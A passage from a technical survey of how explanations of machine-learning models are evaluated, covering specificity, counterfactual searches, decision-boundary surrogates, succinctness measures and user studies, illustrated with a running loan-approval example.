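The highest median scores were 1.31 on the photographs and 1.18 on the digits, not far above the minimum of 1. With ten digits the maximum is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.16. An arbitrary code that highlights a different single pixel for each digit, whatever the image shows, would reach it. So this score has the same weakness as the distance between explanations, and needs a separate test of faithfulness.

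It also can't measure example specificity, because it never compares two inputs. In the loan model, the SHAP values for "approve" are those for "refuse" with the signs reversed. After scaling, the two columns are identical, so the score is 1 for every applicant, even though A and B have clearly different explanations.

### Grading written explanations

Written explanations have no fixed set of numbers to compare, so researchers often have them graded. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* tested four multimodal models, which accept both images and text. Each model was given a few labelled pictures of flowers, pets, textures or everyday objects, then had to classify a new picture and explain its answer in one of four formats: ordinary prose, a list of features, if-then rules, or axioms in a formal logic.

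A separate language model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, graded each of the 4,608 explanations from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. It was given the new picture but not the labelled ones. For specificity, an explanation scores 1 if none of its features are precise, concrete and non-generic, 3 if 34% to 66% are, and 5 if all are. For conciseness, it scores 5 if nothing can be cut without losing meaning, and 4 if one sentence can. A third criterion, local discriminativeness, measures whether the features separate the predicted class from the other options.

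| Format | Specificity | Conciseness | Local discriminativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 3.73 | 4.81 | 3.69 |
| List of features | 3.81 | 4.97 | 3.62 |
| If-then rules | 4.14 | 4.95 | 3.91 |
| Formal axioms | 2.85 | 4.94 | 3.10 |

The rules were the most specific and the axioms the least, while conciseness hardly varied. Qwen3 VL 8B, the smallest model by total size, was the most extreme case. Its axioms contained no unnecessary words (averaging 5.00 for conciseness) but almost no precise details (1.09 for specificity).

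Three researchers checked the grades by scoring 192 of the explanations themselves, with two people scoring each one. The rank correlation between the language model's grades and the average human grade was 0.607 for specificity, 0.656 for local discriminativeness and 0.498 for conciseness. The figure for conciseness is low partly because nearly every explanation got close to full marks, so the grades varied little. The paper doesn't report how well the researchers agreed with each other, so it's unclear how much better a grader could do.

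Specificity grades also depend on the grader. When another language model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, graded the same explanations from the same information, its specificity grades correlated at 0.549 with the original ones. This agreement is high enough to compare formats by their average grades, but too low to rely on the grade of a single explanation.

The larger problem is that the grader checks whether the features in an explanation are visible in the picture, but not whether they affected the classification. A model could recognise a flower by its leaves and then describe its six narrow petals in accurate detail. That description could earn a high grade for specificity, just as "You earn 38 and owe 10" passes the matching test.

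Specificity grades correlated only weakly with whether the classification was correct, at about 0.13 to 0.18. Local discriminativeness grades correlated more strongly, at 0.30 to 0.35 in every format except the axioms, where the correlation was 0.21. The authors take this as a sign that models which find the distinguishing features can also put them into words. That may be true, but a correct answer doesn't show that the stated features produced it. Local discriminativeness compares classes rather than individual images, so two pictures of the same breed of dog could have identical explanations and both get a 5.

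### What can be measured now

A method's lack of specificity is easy to prove by showing that it gives the same explanation to everyone with the same output, as the ranking does. Repeatability is just as easy to test by running the method twice.

Positive evidence of specificity takes more work, but it's possible when there are few features and a researcher can run the model freely on altered inputs. The researcher can first use the matching test to check whether an explanation identifies its case, then change the identifying details to see whether they affect the output. The matching result means little without a description of the other candidates. For example, A's anchor always identifies A when the only alternative is B, but succeeds only 16% of the time among ten random refusals.

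Nobody can yet say how specific the explanations of a large neural network should be. The loan model's rules show which applicants are in the same position and should get the same explanation. When a network's rules are unknown, a method that gives a different explanation for 95% of inputs could reflect real differences or introduce false ones. Written explanations of images are even harder to assess, because testing whether a flower's petals mattered requires changing the petals and nothing else in the picture.

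## Does the explanation show where the decision would change?

An applicant who earns 5 and owes 10 has the same SHAP values as A, although A needs to earn 2 more to get the loan and the other needs to earn 35 more. Both calculations are correct. SHAP runs the model on many other inputs but averages the results, and an average doesn't show how far the approved inputs were from the applicant's own.

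LIME comes closer, because its linear model has a decision boundary, but that boundary can match the real one poorly. LIME gives more weight to samples close to the input, and most of these have the same output, so Vlassopoulos and colleagues argue that the fit is biased towards getting that output right. They also cite Laugel and colleagues, who showed that if several stretches of the boundary are within range, LIME returns their average.

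An explanation can show the decision boundary by giving a point on the other side of it or by fitting a simple model to it.

### Searching for the nearest approval

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treated the search for a counterfactual as a minimisation. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, write it as

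$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

$x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the changed input, $f(x')$ is the model's output for $x'$, and $y'$ is the output the person wants. The squared penalty is zero when the model gives that output. The distance term $d(x, x')$ keeps the change small, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance.

For A, let refusal be 0 and approval 1, and measure distance in thousands. With $\lambda = 1$, leaving the application unchanged gives a loss of 1 and moving to an income of 40 gives a loss of 2, so the best counterfactual would be A's own refused application. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 2, moving to 40 gives the lower loss. Maximising over $\lambda$ makes the penalty as large as necessary, so the answer is always the closest input that gets the wanted output.

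The choice of $y'$ affects how well the counterfactual shows the boundary. Many models output a probability and approve anyone above 0.5. If $y'$ is 1, the formula favours further changes even after the decision has switched, so the counterfactual ends up well past the boundary. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) describes a program, DiCE, which avoids this with a penalty that falls to zero at a threshold slightly above 0.5.

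Finding the minimum can also be difficult. Wachter's approach follows the gradient, so it needs a model whose output changes smoothly. The loan model's output is flat everywhere except at the boundary, which leaves no gradient to follow. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) points out that a gradient search can't guarantee the closest answer. The paper instead translates the model and the distance into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. According to Verma and colleagues, solvers offer guarantees, but only for models that are linear or made of linear pieces. The guarantee matters because people naturally read a counterfactual as a minimum. If a search returned an income of 45 for A, the model would approve A at 45, but A would try to earn 7 more when 2 would be enough.

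Even a perfect search finds only the point that is nearest by the chosen distance measure. Dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation makes B's two routes equally long, but only in the assumed population. If the population's debts ranged evenly from 0 to 40 instead of 0 to 50, the deviation for debt would be 10 instead of 12.5. The debt route would then have length 1 while the income route would still have length 0.8, so the lender would advise B to earn 20 more, even though neither B nor the model had changed.

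Distance is even harder to define for categories. DiCE counts any change of category as 1, so gaining a doctorate is the same distance as moving to a new type of employer. Mothilal and colleagues found that over a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education in a census data set were infeasible. Most of these gave the person a higher degree without making them any older. Such counterfactuals correctly locate a point across the boundary, but one that nobody can reach. Verma and colleagues describe taking a slightly longer route that stays close to the training data, so that the recommended profile at least resembles a real person's.

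### How much of the boundary a counterfactual shows

A counterfactual can be correct and still leave a reader with the wrong idea of the boundary. To measure this, Mothilal and colleagues use a one-nearest-neighbour classifier as a stand-in for the reader. It gives each new point the output of the closest example in its training data, which consists of the original input and its counterfactuals. They sample 1,000 points within 0.5, 1 or 2 median absolute deviations of the input and compare the classifier's outputs with the model's.

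For A, the classifier has one example that the model refuses, (38, 10), and one that the model approves, (40, 10). The classifier therefore approves everyone who earns more than 39, whatever their debt. It approves an applicant who earns 45 and owes 25, but the model refuses them. The counterfactual shows the vertical segment of the staircase at income 40 but not the horizontal segment at debt 20.

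The score may not reveal that the counterfactual is incomplete. Within 0.5 deviations of A, debts range only from 3.75 to 16.25, so no test point is above the horizontal segment and the classifier agrees with the model on 95% of points. Within 2 deviations, excluding impossible negative values, agreement falls to 82%. Reporting only the smallest radius would therefore make the counterfactual look almost complete.

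The measure is also biased towards counterfactuals that overshoot the model's boundary, because the classifier's boundary is always halfway between the input and the counterfactual. If the lender told A to earn 42, the classifier's boundary would be at exactly 40 and agreement at the smallest radius would be 100%. "Earn 4 more" would score higher than "earn 2 more", although it is twice the necessary increase. A lender can detect the overshoot by running the model at points between the input and the counterfactual. In this example, the model approves A at 41, so 42 can't be the minimum.

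More counterfactuals can't correct the mistake about the applicant who earns 45 and owes 25. Each one adds an approved example, and A is the classifier's only refused example, so the area the classifier approves can only grow. A near miss, such as a refused applicant who earns 40 and owes 21, would help, but counterfactual methods don't normally return near misses.

Mothilal and colleagues used the measure to compare DiCE with LIME, whose linear model can predict the same test points. They explained neural networks trained on four data sets about income, credit, loans and bail. Their main score was F1, which combines the share of predicted switches that are real with the share of real switches that the classifier finds, and has a maximum of 1. On the income data, with four counterfactuals and the smallest radius, DiCE scored 0.44 and LIME 0.19. DiCE also did better in most other settings,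 although its classifier used at most 11 examples and LIME used 5,000 samples. The main exception was one of the loan data sets, where DiCE with ten counterfactuals missed many of the real switches.

This is reasonable evidence that counterfactuals convey more of the boundary than LIME does. But 0.44 is a low score, and a reader who guessed the way the classifier does would often be wrong. DiCE's main innovation, making the counterfactuals differ from one another, also had little effect on this score. Simpler searches did about as well on three of the four data sets. Mothilal and colleagues call a study with people the gold standard and leave it to future work.

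### Fitting a line to the boundary

A counterfactual leaves the reader to work out which differences matter, which is hard when the input has many features. Vlassopoulos and colleagues instead fit a linear surrogate where the decision changes. For a table of data, their method has three steps:

1. Take the training cases closest to the input that have the opposite output. On the straight line from the input to each one, repeatedly halve the interval that contains the switch until it pins down a boundary point. Keep the closest of these points.
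2. Generate new points around it, on both sides of the boundary, and record the model's decision on each.
3. Fit a linear model to those decisions. Its coefficients give the direction of the smallest change that would switch the output.

For B, the first step would find a point close to an income of 60 and a debt of 20. The linear model would then put almost all its weight on debt, and its own boundary would show roughly how much debt B has to pay off. It would not show that B could instead raise their income to 80. The method also works less well near a corner of the staircase, where no straight line fits.

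To test whether it finds the right coefficients, Vlassopoulos and colleagues needed a boundary they already knew. They wrote a program that draws flowers from five numbers: petal length ($PL$), petal width ($PW$), sepal length ($SL$), sepal width and colour ($C$). A flower belongs to class A if

$$0.33PL + 0.33PW + 0.33C < 0.5 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.33PL + 0.33PW + 0.33SL > 0.4,$$

and otherwise to class B. Each condition defines a flat surface, or hyperplane, and sepal width plays no part in either. They trained a neural network on 4,000 images without giving it the five numbers. It classified 98.75% of 2,000 new images correctly, so its boundary must be close to the true one.

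Individual pixels mean little to a reader, so the image version of the method uses an autoencoder to compress each image into a few numbers, which make distances between images more meaningful. It also uses labelled examples to find which directions correspond to attributes such as "long petals". The table gives average results for 50 images. Similarity is 1 when the explanation's coefficients are in the same proportions as the hyperplane's. The last column shows how far one must move in the explanation's direction before the network's decision changes.

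| Method | Similarity to the nearer hyperplane | Similarity to the better-matching hyperplane | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-fitted surrogate | 0.858 | 0.925 | 0.6 |
| LIME variant | 0.570 | 0.719 | 1.0 |
| CEM-MAF (contrastive examples) | 0.458 | 0.640 | 1.0 |
| One linear model for all images | 0.403 | 0.454 | 1.8 |

Crossing the nearer hyperplane doesn't always change the decision. Some class B flowers fail both conditions, so crossing one hyperplane leaves them in class B. In the loan model, an applicant who earns 38 and owes 25 is closest to the income threshold but would still be refused after crossing it.

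When the methods worked directly from the five numbers, the boundary-fitted surrogate's similarity to the better-matching hyperplane rose to 0.998, compared with 0.773 for LIME. The gap therefore comes mainly from the explanation methods, not the network or the autoencoder.

The flower example favours the new method because a linear surrogate suits a boundary made of flat pieces. On real data its advantage was much smaller. The average distance to the boundary was 2.0 for the new method and 2.1 for the LIME variant on photographs of celebrities, and 1.18 against 1.30 for heart patients. Explanations for individual cases could still differ greatly. For one heart patient, the number of major blood vessels counted strongly towards disease in the boundary-fitted explanation and strongly against it in LIME's. Vlassopoulos and colleagues accept that both could be right, since LIME describes the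 probabilities around the patient, but only the boundary-fitted explanation was a good guide to what would change that patient's classification.

### Why the smallest change can mislead for images

A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels contains 49,152 numbers, and changing each of them by an amount too small to see can add up to a large change in a network's output. The smallest change that switches the output from "smiling" to "serious" may therefore be a faint pattern spread over the whole face, with the smile intact. Researchers call this an adversarial perturbation. It crosses the decision boundary and meets the formal definition of a counterfactual, but a person who compares the two photographs learns nothing from it.

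Many image methods therefore use a generative model to keep the counterfactual realistic. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that this isn't enough, because a network's output can also have small irregularities among realistic images. They start from three criteria that Swartout and Moore proposed for expert systems in 1993 and adapt them to counterfactuals:

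- Fidelity: the change is plausible, and the model responds to it strongly instead of barely switching.
- Understandability: only a few meaningful features change.
- Sufficiency: the method returns several different counterfactuals, so that a developer can find more than one flaw.

Their method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), has a mechanism for each. It keeps images realistic with a diffusion model and searches using a copy of the network trained to respond more smoothly. It restores the original pixels wherever a change isn't needed. It then blocks the changes it has already used, so the next counterfactual must be different.

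To measure fidelity, Bender and colleagues trained another copy of the network and counted how many of the successful counterfactuals also switched the copy's decision. An adversarial pattern usually exploits one particular set of weights and fails on the copy. They report SCE as the best on five of six combinations of images and network. However, this score leaves out the images for which a method found no counterfactual at all. Multiplying it by the share of images on which each method succeeded gives the percentage of all images with a counterfactual that worked on both networks:

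| Images (network) | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces (ResNet-18) | 97 | 91 | 78 | 75 |
| Blond hair (ResNet-18) | 41 | 59 | 39 | 89 |
| Smiling faces with a planted tag (ResNet-18) | 19 | 11 | 9 | 94 |
| Smiling faces with a planted tag (ViT-16B) | 32 | 14 | 8 | 42 |
| Artificial squares (ResNet-18) | 3 | 9 | 9 | 96 |
| Tissue samples (ResNet-18) | 16 | 41 | 47 | 53 |

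SCE ranks first in five rows and last in the sixth. The test may also favour SCE, because SCE searches with one copy of the network and the test uses another. A counterfactual that works on the first copy is more likely to work on the second.

A separate test avoids this problem. Four of the combinations contained a misleading association, such as a tag in the corner of the smiling photographs. A simulated user with perfect knowledge used the counterfactuals to correct the training data, and the network then learned from the corrected data. This removed 22% to 93% of the network's errors with SCE's counterfactuals, compared with 9% to 38% for the best rival on each combination. A real developer would notice less than the simulated user, but the comparison between methods is still useful.

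SCE only partly meets the boundary-highlighting criterion. Bender and colleagues prefer a decisive change to one feature over the smallest change that would alter the decision. For a photograph already on the border between "smiling" and "serious", they would change the mouth clearly and leave everything else alone. A viewer can then see which feature matters, but not how small a change would have been enough. This approach would suit tabular data poorly, because "Earn 60" would be clear advice to A but would hide the threshold of 40.

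### Comparing the case with typical ones

Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *DiffCAM*, reject the shortest route to the boundary for a different reason. They imagine a model that predicts from reading and writing scores whether a student will pass a language test. Writing is harder, so the model relies on it more, and improving in writing is usually the shortest way across the boundary. One student fails despite writing as well as the average student who passes, because her reading is poor. A method that follows the shortest route would attribute her failure to her writing. Li and colleagues think her reading is the better explanation, since that is how she differs from the students who passed.

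Their method compares the case with a reference group, such as the images of another class. If $z$ contains the network's features for the case, $\hat\mu$ is the group's average and $S_v$ measures how the features vary within the group, the weights are

$$w = S_v^{-1}(z - \hat\mu).$$

A feature gets a large weight if the case differs from the group on that feature and the group's members are similar to one another. The method then uses the weights to combine the network's feature maps into a saliency map.

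DiffCAM scored slightly better than existing methods in several tests. On chest X-rays with pneumonia, its agreement with experts' boxes was 0.492 out of a maximum of 1, against 0.467 for Grad-CAM. When locating objects in ordinary photographs, it was practically level with the best rival. In a test with birds, the map had to mark the parts that distinguish one species from another. DiffCAM scored highest when the two species were similar, with an overlap with the correct parts of 0.20, against 0.15 for the next best method. When the two species were chosen at random, it came second to CounteRGAN, with 0.18 against 0.20.

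Maps score well on these tests if they highlight what people consider important, but none of the tests measures whether a map shows where the decision would change. DiffCAM couldn't show this even in principle, because it doesn't use the model's predictions. If the network's threshold changed but its features didn't, the map would stay the same.

In the loan model, the average approved applicant earns about 77 and owes about 18. Applicant A earns only half as much, which is true but discouraging to hear when A needs to earn only 2 more to be approved. Applicant B falls short on both income and debt, although paying off some debt would be enough. Comparing applicants with typical approved cases can tell them how they differ from the people who get loans, which is a reasonable thing to ask, but applicants who want to know what to change need to know where the decision boundary is.

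### What people gain from seeing the boundary

People seem to find some attributions harder to use near the decision boundary, where a small change could alter the outcome. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* with 46 people with data science experience. A model sorted Boston homes into three price classes. Participants studied either SHAP or LIME explanations of three homes in the low-price class, then answered questions about how the features affected the model's classification of two new homes. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 1.

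With SHAP, the average score was 8.18 for the home far from the boundary and 5.55 for the one near it. With LIME, the scores were 5.42 and 6.0, not a significant difference. The SHAP result is only suggestive, because the study had one home at each distance and the two may have differed in other ways. Practice can't easily explain the drop, since participants answered the questions about the nearer home second. Participants also judged the difficulty poorly. Of the 20 asked, 15 thought the far home was harder, yet none of those 15 had answered the questions about the nearer one correctly.

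Jalali and colleagues also tested whether examples from near the boundary help. Participants tried to predict the model's output for two homes that it had misclassified. They then saw explanations of counterfactual and misclassified homes and tried again. Correct predictions rose from 20 to 31 out of 48 with LIME, and from 15 to 23 out of 44 with SHAP. The homes and questions were the same both times, and no comparison group repeated the task without the new examples, so some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt. The study also can't separate the effect of the counterfactuals from that of the misclassified homes.

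van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, made a more direct comparison between rules, which state the decision boundary, and examples, which don't. According to the abstract reproduced by appliedAI, the setting was a system that helps people manage their diabetes, and the study measured understanding, persuasion and performance. Unsigned reading notes on *Evaluating XAI* summarise the results. The researchers expected the rules to improve people's understanding of the system and therefore their performance. The rules did help participants identify the factor that had decided the system's advice, but neither rules nor examples taught them to predict what the system would do.

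If the notes are accurate, this fits what the nearest-neighbour classifier does with A's counterfactual. A rule about one case shows one segment of the boundary, which is enough to identify the deciding factor but not to predict decisions elsewhere. The boundary method that Hase and Bansal tested also had no clear effect on prediction, though their study was too small to rule out an effect.

Arora's editing task suits this criterion better than a prediction test does, but it rewarded any edit, large or small, that lowered the model's confidence. In a better test, participants would look for the smallest edit that changes the model's decision, and researchers would then run the model to check whether the edit works and how much of it was unnecessary.

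## What short explanations and pictures gain and hide

Researchers measure succinctness by counting what is in an explanation, but deciding what to count is difficult. For text, they usually count words, and for rule lists they count rules or conditions. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (2024) names the number of rules and the reduction ratio as the two most common measures in its field. The reduction ratio measures how much of the original program an explanation cuts away.

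For counterfactuals, Nauta and colleagues list as measures both the number of changed features and the distance from the original input. These can rank the same counterfactuals in opposite orders. For example, an applicant who earns 30 and owes 30 can get the loan by earning 10 more and owing 10 less, or by earning 50 more. The second option is shorter because it changes only one feature, but the change is much larger.

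### Measuring the size of an attribution

Most of the numbers in an attribution may be tiny, so counting them reveals little. Researchers therefore measure how far the attribution is concentrated on a few features. One such measure is the entropy of the features' shares $p_i$, which is lower for simpler explanations. Another is the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth and which Chalasani and colleagues (2018) applied to attributions in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*. With the shares of all $d$ features sorted from smallest to largest, it is

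$$G = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(2i-d-1)\,p_{(i)}.$$

The index is 0 if all features have equal shares. If one feature has the entire share, the index is $1 - 1/d$, which is close to 1 when the number of features, $d$, is large. A higher value therefore means a simpler explanation.

*DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, reports both measures alongside the share of features above a small threshold. These measures don't always agree. Suppose one explanation of a ten-feature model splits the attribution equally between two features, while another gives 88% to one feature and spreads the other 12% evenly over the remaining nine.

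| Measure | Two features with 50% each | One feature with 88%, nine with 1.3% each |
|---|---|---|
| Features with any weight | 2 | 10 |
| Features with more than 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy (lower is simpler) | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Gini index (higher is simpler) | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The explanation with two equal features scores better on the plain count and the Gini index, while the other scores better on the threshold count and the entropy. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found the same conflict between the Gini index and entropy in saliency maps. Maps from one method, IDGI, had a few extremely bright pixels on a flickering background, a pattern that scores well on the Gini index. Maps from the paper's own method had no such peaks but a quiet background, which scores well on entropy. The paper calculated the two measures from different renderings of the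 maps, which may account for part of the conflict.

The Gini index has some mathematical support. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), Hurley and Rickard compared measures of sparsity against six conditions in 2009, and only the Gini index and one other measure met them all. But the conditions cover how a good measure should respond to changes in a set of numbers, not whether a person would rather read "these two features mattered equally" or "it was nearly all this one".

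The result also depends on what counts as one feature. A photograph can have tens of thousands of pixels but only a few dozen regions, and DocXEval first adds up the attributions within groups of features. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) makes the comparison fairer by taking the same number of items from every type of explanation for a given input, then comparing the entropy of their scores. Lists of the same length may still differ in how easy they are to follow.

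### Why a short explanation can be hard to use

*Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, states the usual assumption that a few prominent features make an explanation easier to interpret. This seems reasonable when all else is equal, which it often isn't. Ten familiar features, such as age, rent and salary, may be easier to use than two obscure ones. The farm worker's anchor was short but included the obscure "fnlwgt". In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) warn that people who don't know what a model's terms mean can't understand it or ask useful what-if questions. Removing some of the terms doesn't help if the confusing ones remain.

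How an explanation is organised matters too. With a balanced decision tree of 1,024 outcomes, an applicant reaches a decision by answering ten yes-or-no questions. Finding the right line in a list of 1,024 rules could mean reading nearly all of them. Weld and Bansal make a similar point about a type of model that can be shown as one graph for each feature, with optional graphs for pairs of features. Each graph is easy to read, but there can be 45 pair graphs for 10 features and 190 for 20.

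Comparing the sizes of different types of explanation is harder still. *FunnyBirds* (2023) points out that a heat map takes far more memory than a complicated formula, but most people would find the heat map easier to understand. The paper concludes that properly comparing the compactness of different explanation types requires asking people.

A short explanation may also be more convincing than it should be. Weld and Bansal describe the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's finding that people preferred explanations with one cause to those with several, even when the longer explanation was more likely to be true. A lender who chose explanations by asking customers which they liked could therefore end up with short ones that leave out real causes.

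### Brevity and accuracy

Weld and Bansal argue that ease of understanding and faithfulness almost always conflict, because any simplification of a large neural network's workings makes the explanation less faithful.

An explanation can be shorter than a summary of the whole model if it covers fewer cases. Weld and Bansal note that explaining a single case amounts to fixing some of the variables. If applicant A's debt stays at 10, the loan model's three thresholds reduce to one rule, "approve from an income of 40". That rule is completely accurate for a debt of 10 but can be wrong for others. So an explanation's length means little unless the reader also knows which cases it covers.

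When explanations have the same scope, plotting faithfulness against length is more informative than reporting either one alone. The table shows the best rule list of each length for the loan model and how often it agrees with the model in the assumed population.

| Conditions | Rule list | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refuse everyone | 64% |
| 1 | Approve if income is at least 80 | 84% |
| 2 | Approve if income is at least 40 and debt is at most 20 | 88% |
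| 3 | Approve if income is at least 40 and debt is at most 20, or if income is at least 80 | 100% |

The second condition adds only 4 percentage points, but the third adds 12, so an analyst who stopped at two might decide that longer lists aren't worth the trouble. The shorter list is correctly described as having two conditions and being 88% faithful, but neither figure shows that one more condition would make it perfectly faithful. A curve of faithfulness against length also lets readers compare two methods at whatever length they can manage, which matters if one method is better when short and the other when long.

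Effective complexity, the fourth measure in DocXEval, corresponds to a single point on such a curve. Nguyen and Martínez (2020) proposed it in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*. They keep the $k$ features with the largest attributions at their actual values, vary all the others and calculate the expected loss. The effective complexity is the smallest $k$ that keeps the loss within a chosen tolerance. In the loan model, a changed decision counts as a loss of 1. With A's income fixed at 38, the model refuses whatever the debt is, so A's effective complexity is 1. With B's debt fixed at 30, the model approves the 20% of applicants who earn at least 80, which gives an expected loss of 0.2. B's effective complexity is therefore 1 if the tolerance is 0.25 and 2 if it is 0.1, so the value means very little unless the tolerance is reported with it.

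Researchers often evaluate saliency maps by plotting a curve, then summarise it in a single number that hides its shape. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) black out the top 10% of highlighted pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, recording the model's output at each step, and report the area under the resulting curve. A single number makes methods easy to rank, but a method that finds the few most important pixels at once can have the same area as one that does well only after half the picture is black.

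For written explanations, *Summarize-then-Answer* (2021) also measured length and content separately. It divided the length of the original paragraph by the length of the explanation, then asked five crowd workers whether the explanation alone was enough to answer a question. The workers also had to answer the question, and a wrong answer counted as a "no" even if they had found the explanation sufficient. This check is useful because people can easily overestimate what they have learned from a short text, and it is more informative than grading conciseness alone.

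### Two features or eight

None of these measures shows whether people do better with less to read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model that used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for almost all the apartments, so differences in what participants did must have come from how the model was presented.

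The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. After ten practice apartments, the rest guessed the model's prediction for each of twelve more, saw the actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high.

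People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. People who saw all eight weights did worst, worse even than those who saw no weights. This is good evidence for succinctness as a criterion if the aim is to predict a model.

The people who saw the two weights understood the model best, but this didn't carry over to the other tasks. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its weights, although following it would have improved their estimates. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights corrected the model less than people who didn't (p = 0.003). The number of features had no strong effect on how much people corrected it.

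The other experiments looked for the reason:

- The second, with 750 new participants, used lower prices in case New York's had confused people. The results were much the same.
- In the third, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they saw the model. Seeing the weights then made no significant difference to how well they corrected its mistakes.
- The fourth, with 800 participants, used only the two-feature model and warned half of them when an apartment had an unusual layout. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less. With it, there was no significant difference.

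Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people too much information, which made them overlook the strange layout. If so, a shorter explanation would not solve the problem, because two weights were already enough to cause it. Warning people about unusual cases seems to work better.

The study is a limited test of succinctness. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, so the two-feature model had a shorter explanation, but the screen showed just as much information. The authors acknowledge that people may also have distrusted a model that ignored the number of bedrooms. A different pair of features might have given different results.

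### What a picture leaves out

One reason to want visualisation as well as succinctness is that a picture can present a lot of information without making people read it line by line. Some researchers treat the two as almost the same. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) cites work that defines an explanation's complexity as its visual clarity. But a clear picture can still be inaccurate or misleading. It is useful to ask separately whether a picture can hold the explanation's content, whether people read it correctly, and whether it helps them do anything.

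The loan model's staircase plot shows the whole model because the model has only two features. Most models have more, so a decision-surface plot varies two features and keeps the others at the person's own values. A model with seven features has 21 possible plots for each person, and even all 21 together would not show what happens if three features change at once.

A plot that holds the other features fixed can hide the change that matters. Suppose the lender adds a third feature to the loan model, years in the current job, and raises the lower income threshold from 40 to 60 for anyone with less than two years in their job. A has been in the same job for three years, so A's plot of income and debt still shows the boundary at 40. A then finds a new job that pays 45 and applies again. The plot shows an approval at that income, but the model rejects the application because changing jobs also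 changed A's years in the current job, which the plot held fixed.

A plot can also fail to show any boundary. If the lender refused everyone who had missed a payment in the past year, a plot of income and debt for such a person would show "refuse" everywhere. The person might conclude that nothing could help, when waiting a few months would be enough.

### How people read explanations

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people know what an explanation doesn't tell them. Their 200 participants were crowd workers in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each saw explanations of either a logistic regression or a decision tree that estimated a person's risk of disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index.

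Every participant saw four types of explanation: a bar chart of each feature's overall importance, a decision-surface plot, a counterfactual sentence and the model itself. Each explanation came with a different disease and patient, so that participants couldn't combine what they learned from each. The models were simple enough for all the explanations to be completely accurate, so any mistake had to come from participants misreading them.

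For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Only one of the statements could be settled from the explanation, so the right answer to the other was always "cannot infer". The plot, for example, could show whether raising a person's glucose to a certain level would change the result, but not whether glucose and BMI were the most influential of the seven factors.

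| Explanation | Correct about what it shows | Correct about what it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-surface plot | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The paper gives the exact figure in the last column only for counterfactuals. The other three are estimates from its regression coefficients. By these figures, roughly three-quarters of readers drew a conclusion that the plot didn't support. Many thought the two features in the plot must be the most important ones, but Xuan and colleagues had picked them at random from the features the model used.

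People were also too sure of their mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 72 for statements they could judge from the explanation and 67 for those they couldn't. For the first kind, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who didn't. But when the explanation didn't give enough information, people who wrongly thought they knew the answer tended to be more confident than those who chose "cannot infer". That difference was significant for feature importance and the model itself, but not for the plot or the counterfactual.

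Some of this may reflect a general reluctance to answer "cannot infer". It was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average. That reluctance should affect all four explanations equally, though, whereas participants did significantly better with counterfactuals than with the other three. People found the plot and the bar chart easiest to understand and read them most accurately, but these two also appear to have led to the most unsupported conclusions.

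These results can't show that pictures are easier to read than text, because each type of explanation had its own format and statements. One comparison suggests that a picture alone makes little difference. People understood the decision tree, which was shown as a diagram, about as well as the logistic regression, which was shown as an equation with a table of weights.

### Which question a heat map answers

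A saliency map contains no statements that could be wrong, but Elisha and colleagues argue that viewers usually aren't told which question it answers. If a network classifies a photograph as a husky, the viewer may want to know why it chose "husky", why it chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", or why it classified the animal as a dog at all. Fur texture might explain why the network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but be irrelevant to why it classified the animal as a dog and not a cat. A viewer who sees the fur highlighted can't tell which question the map answers.

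Elisha and colleagues sort the questions by whether they are about one answer alone or one answer compared with another, and by whether they concern a narrow class, such as huskies, or a broad group, such as dogs. They propose four scores for questions that existing tests mostly don't cover. For each score, they black out the highlighted pixels in steps and check whether the network's probabilities change as the question implies.

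| Question | What should happen as the highlighted pixels disappear |
|---|---|
| Why a car? | All types of car become less likely |
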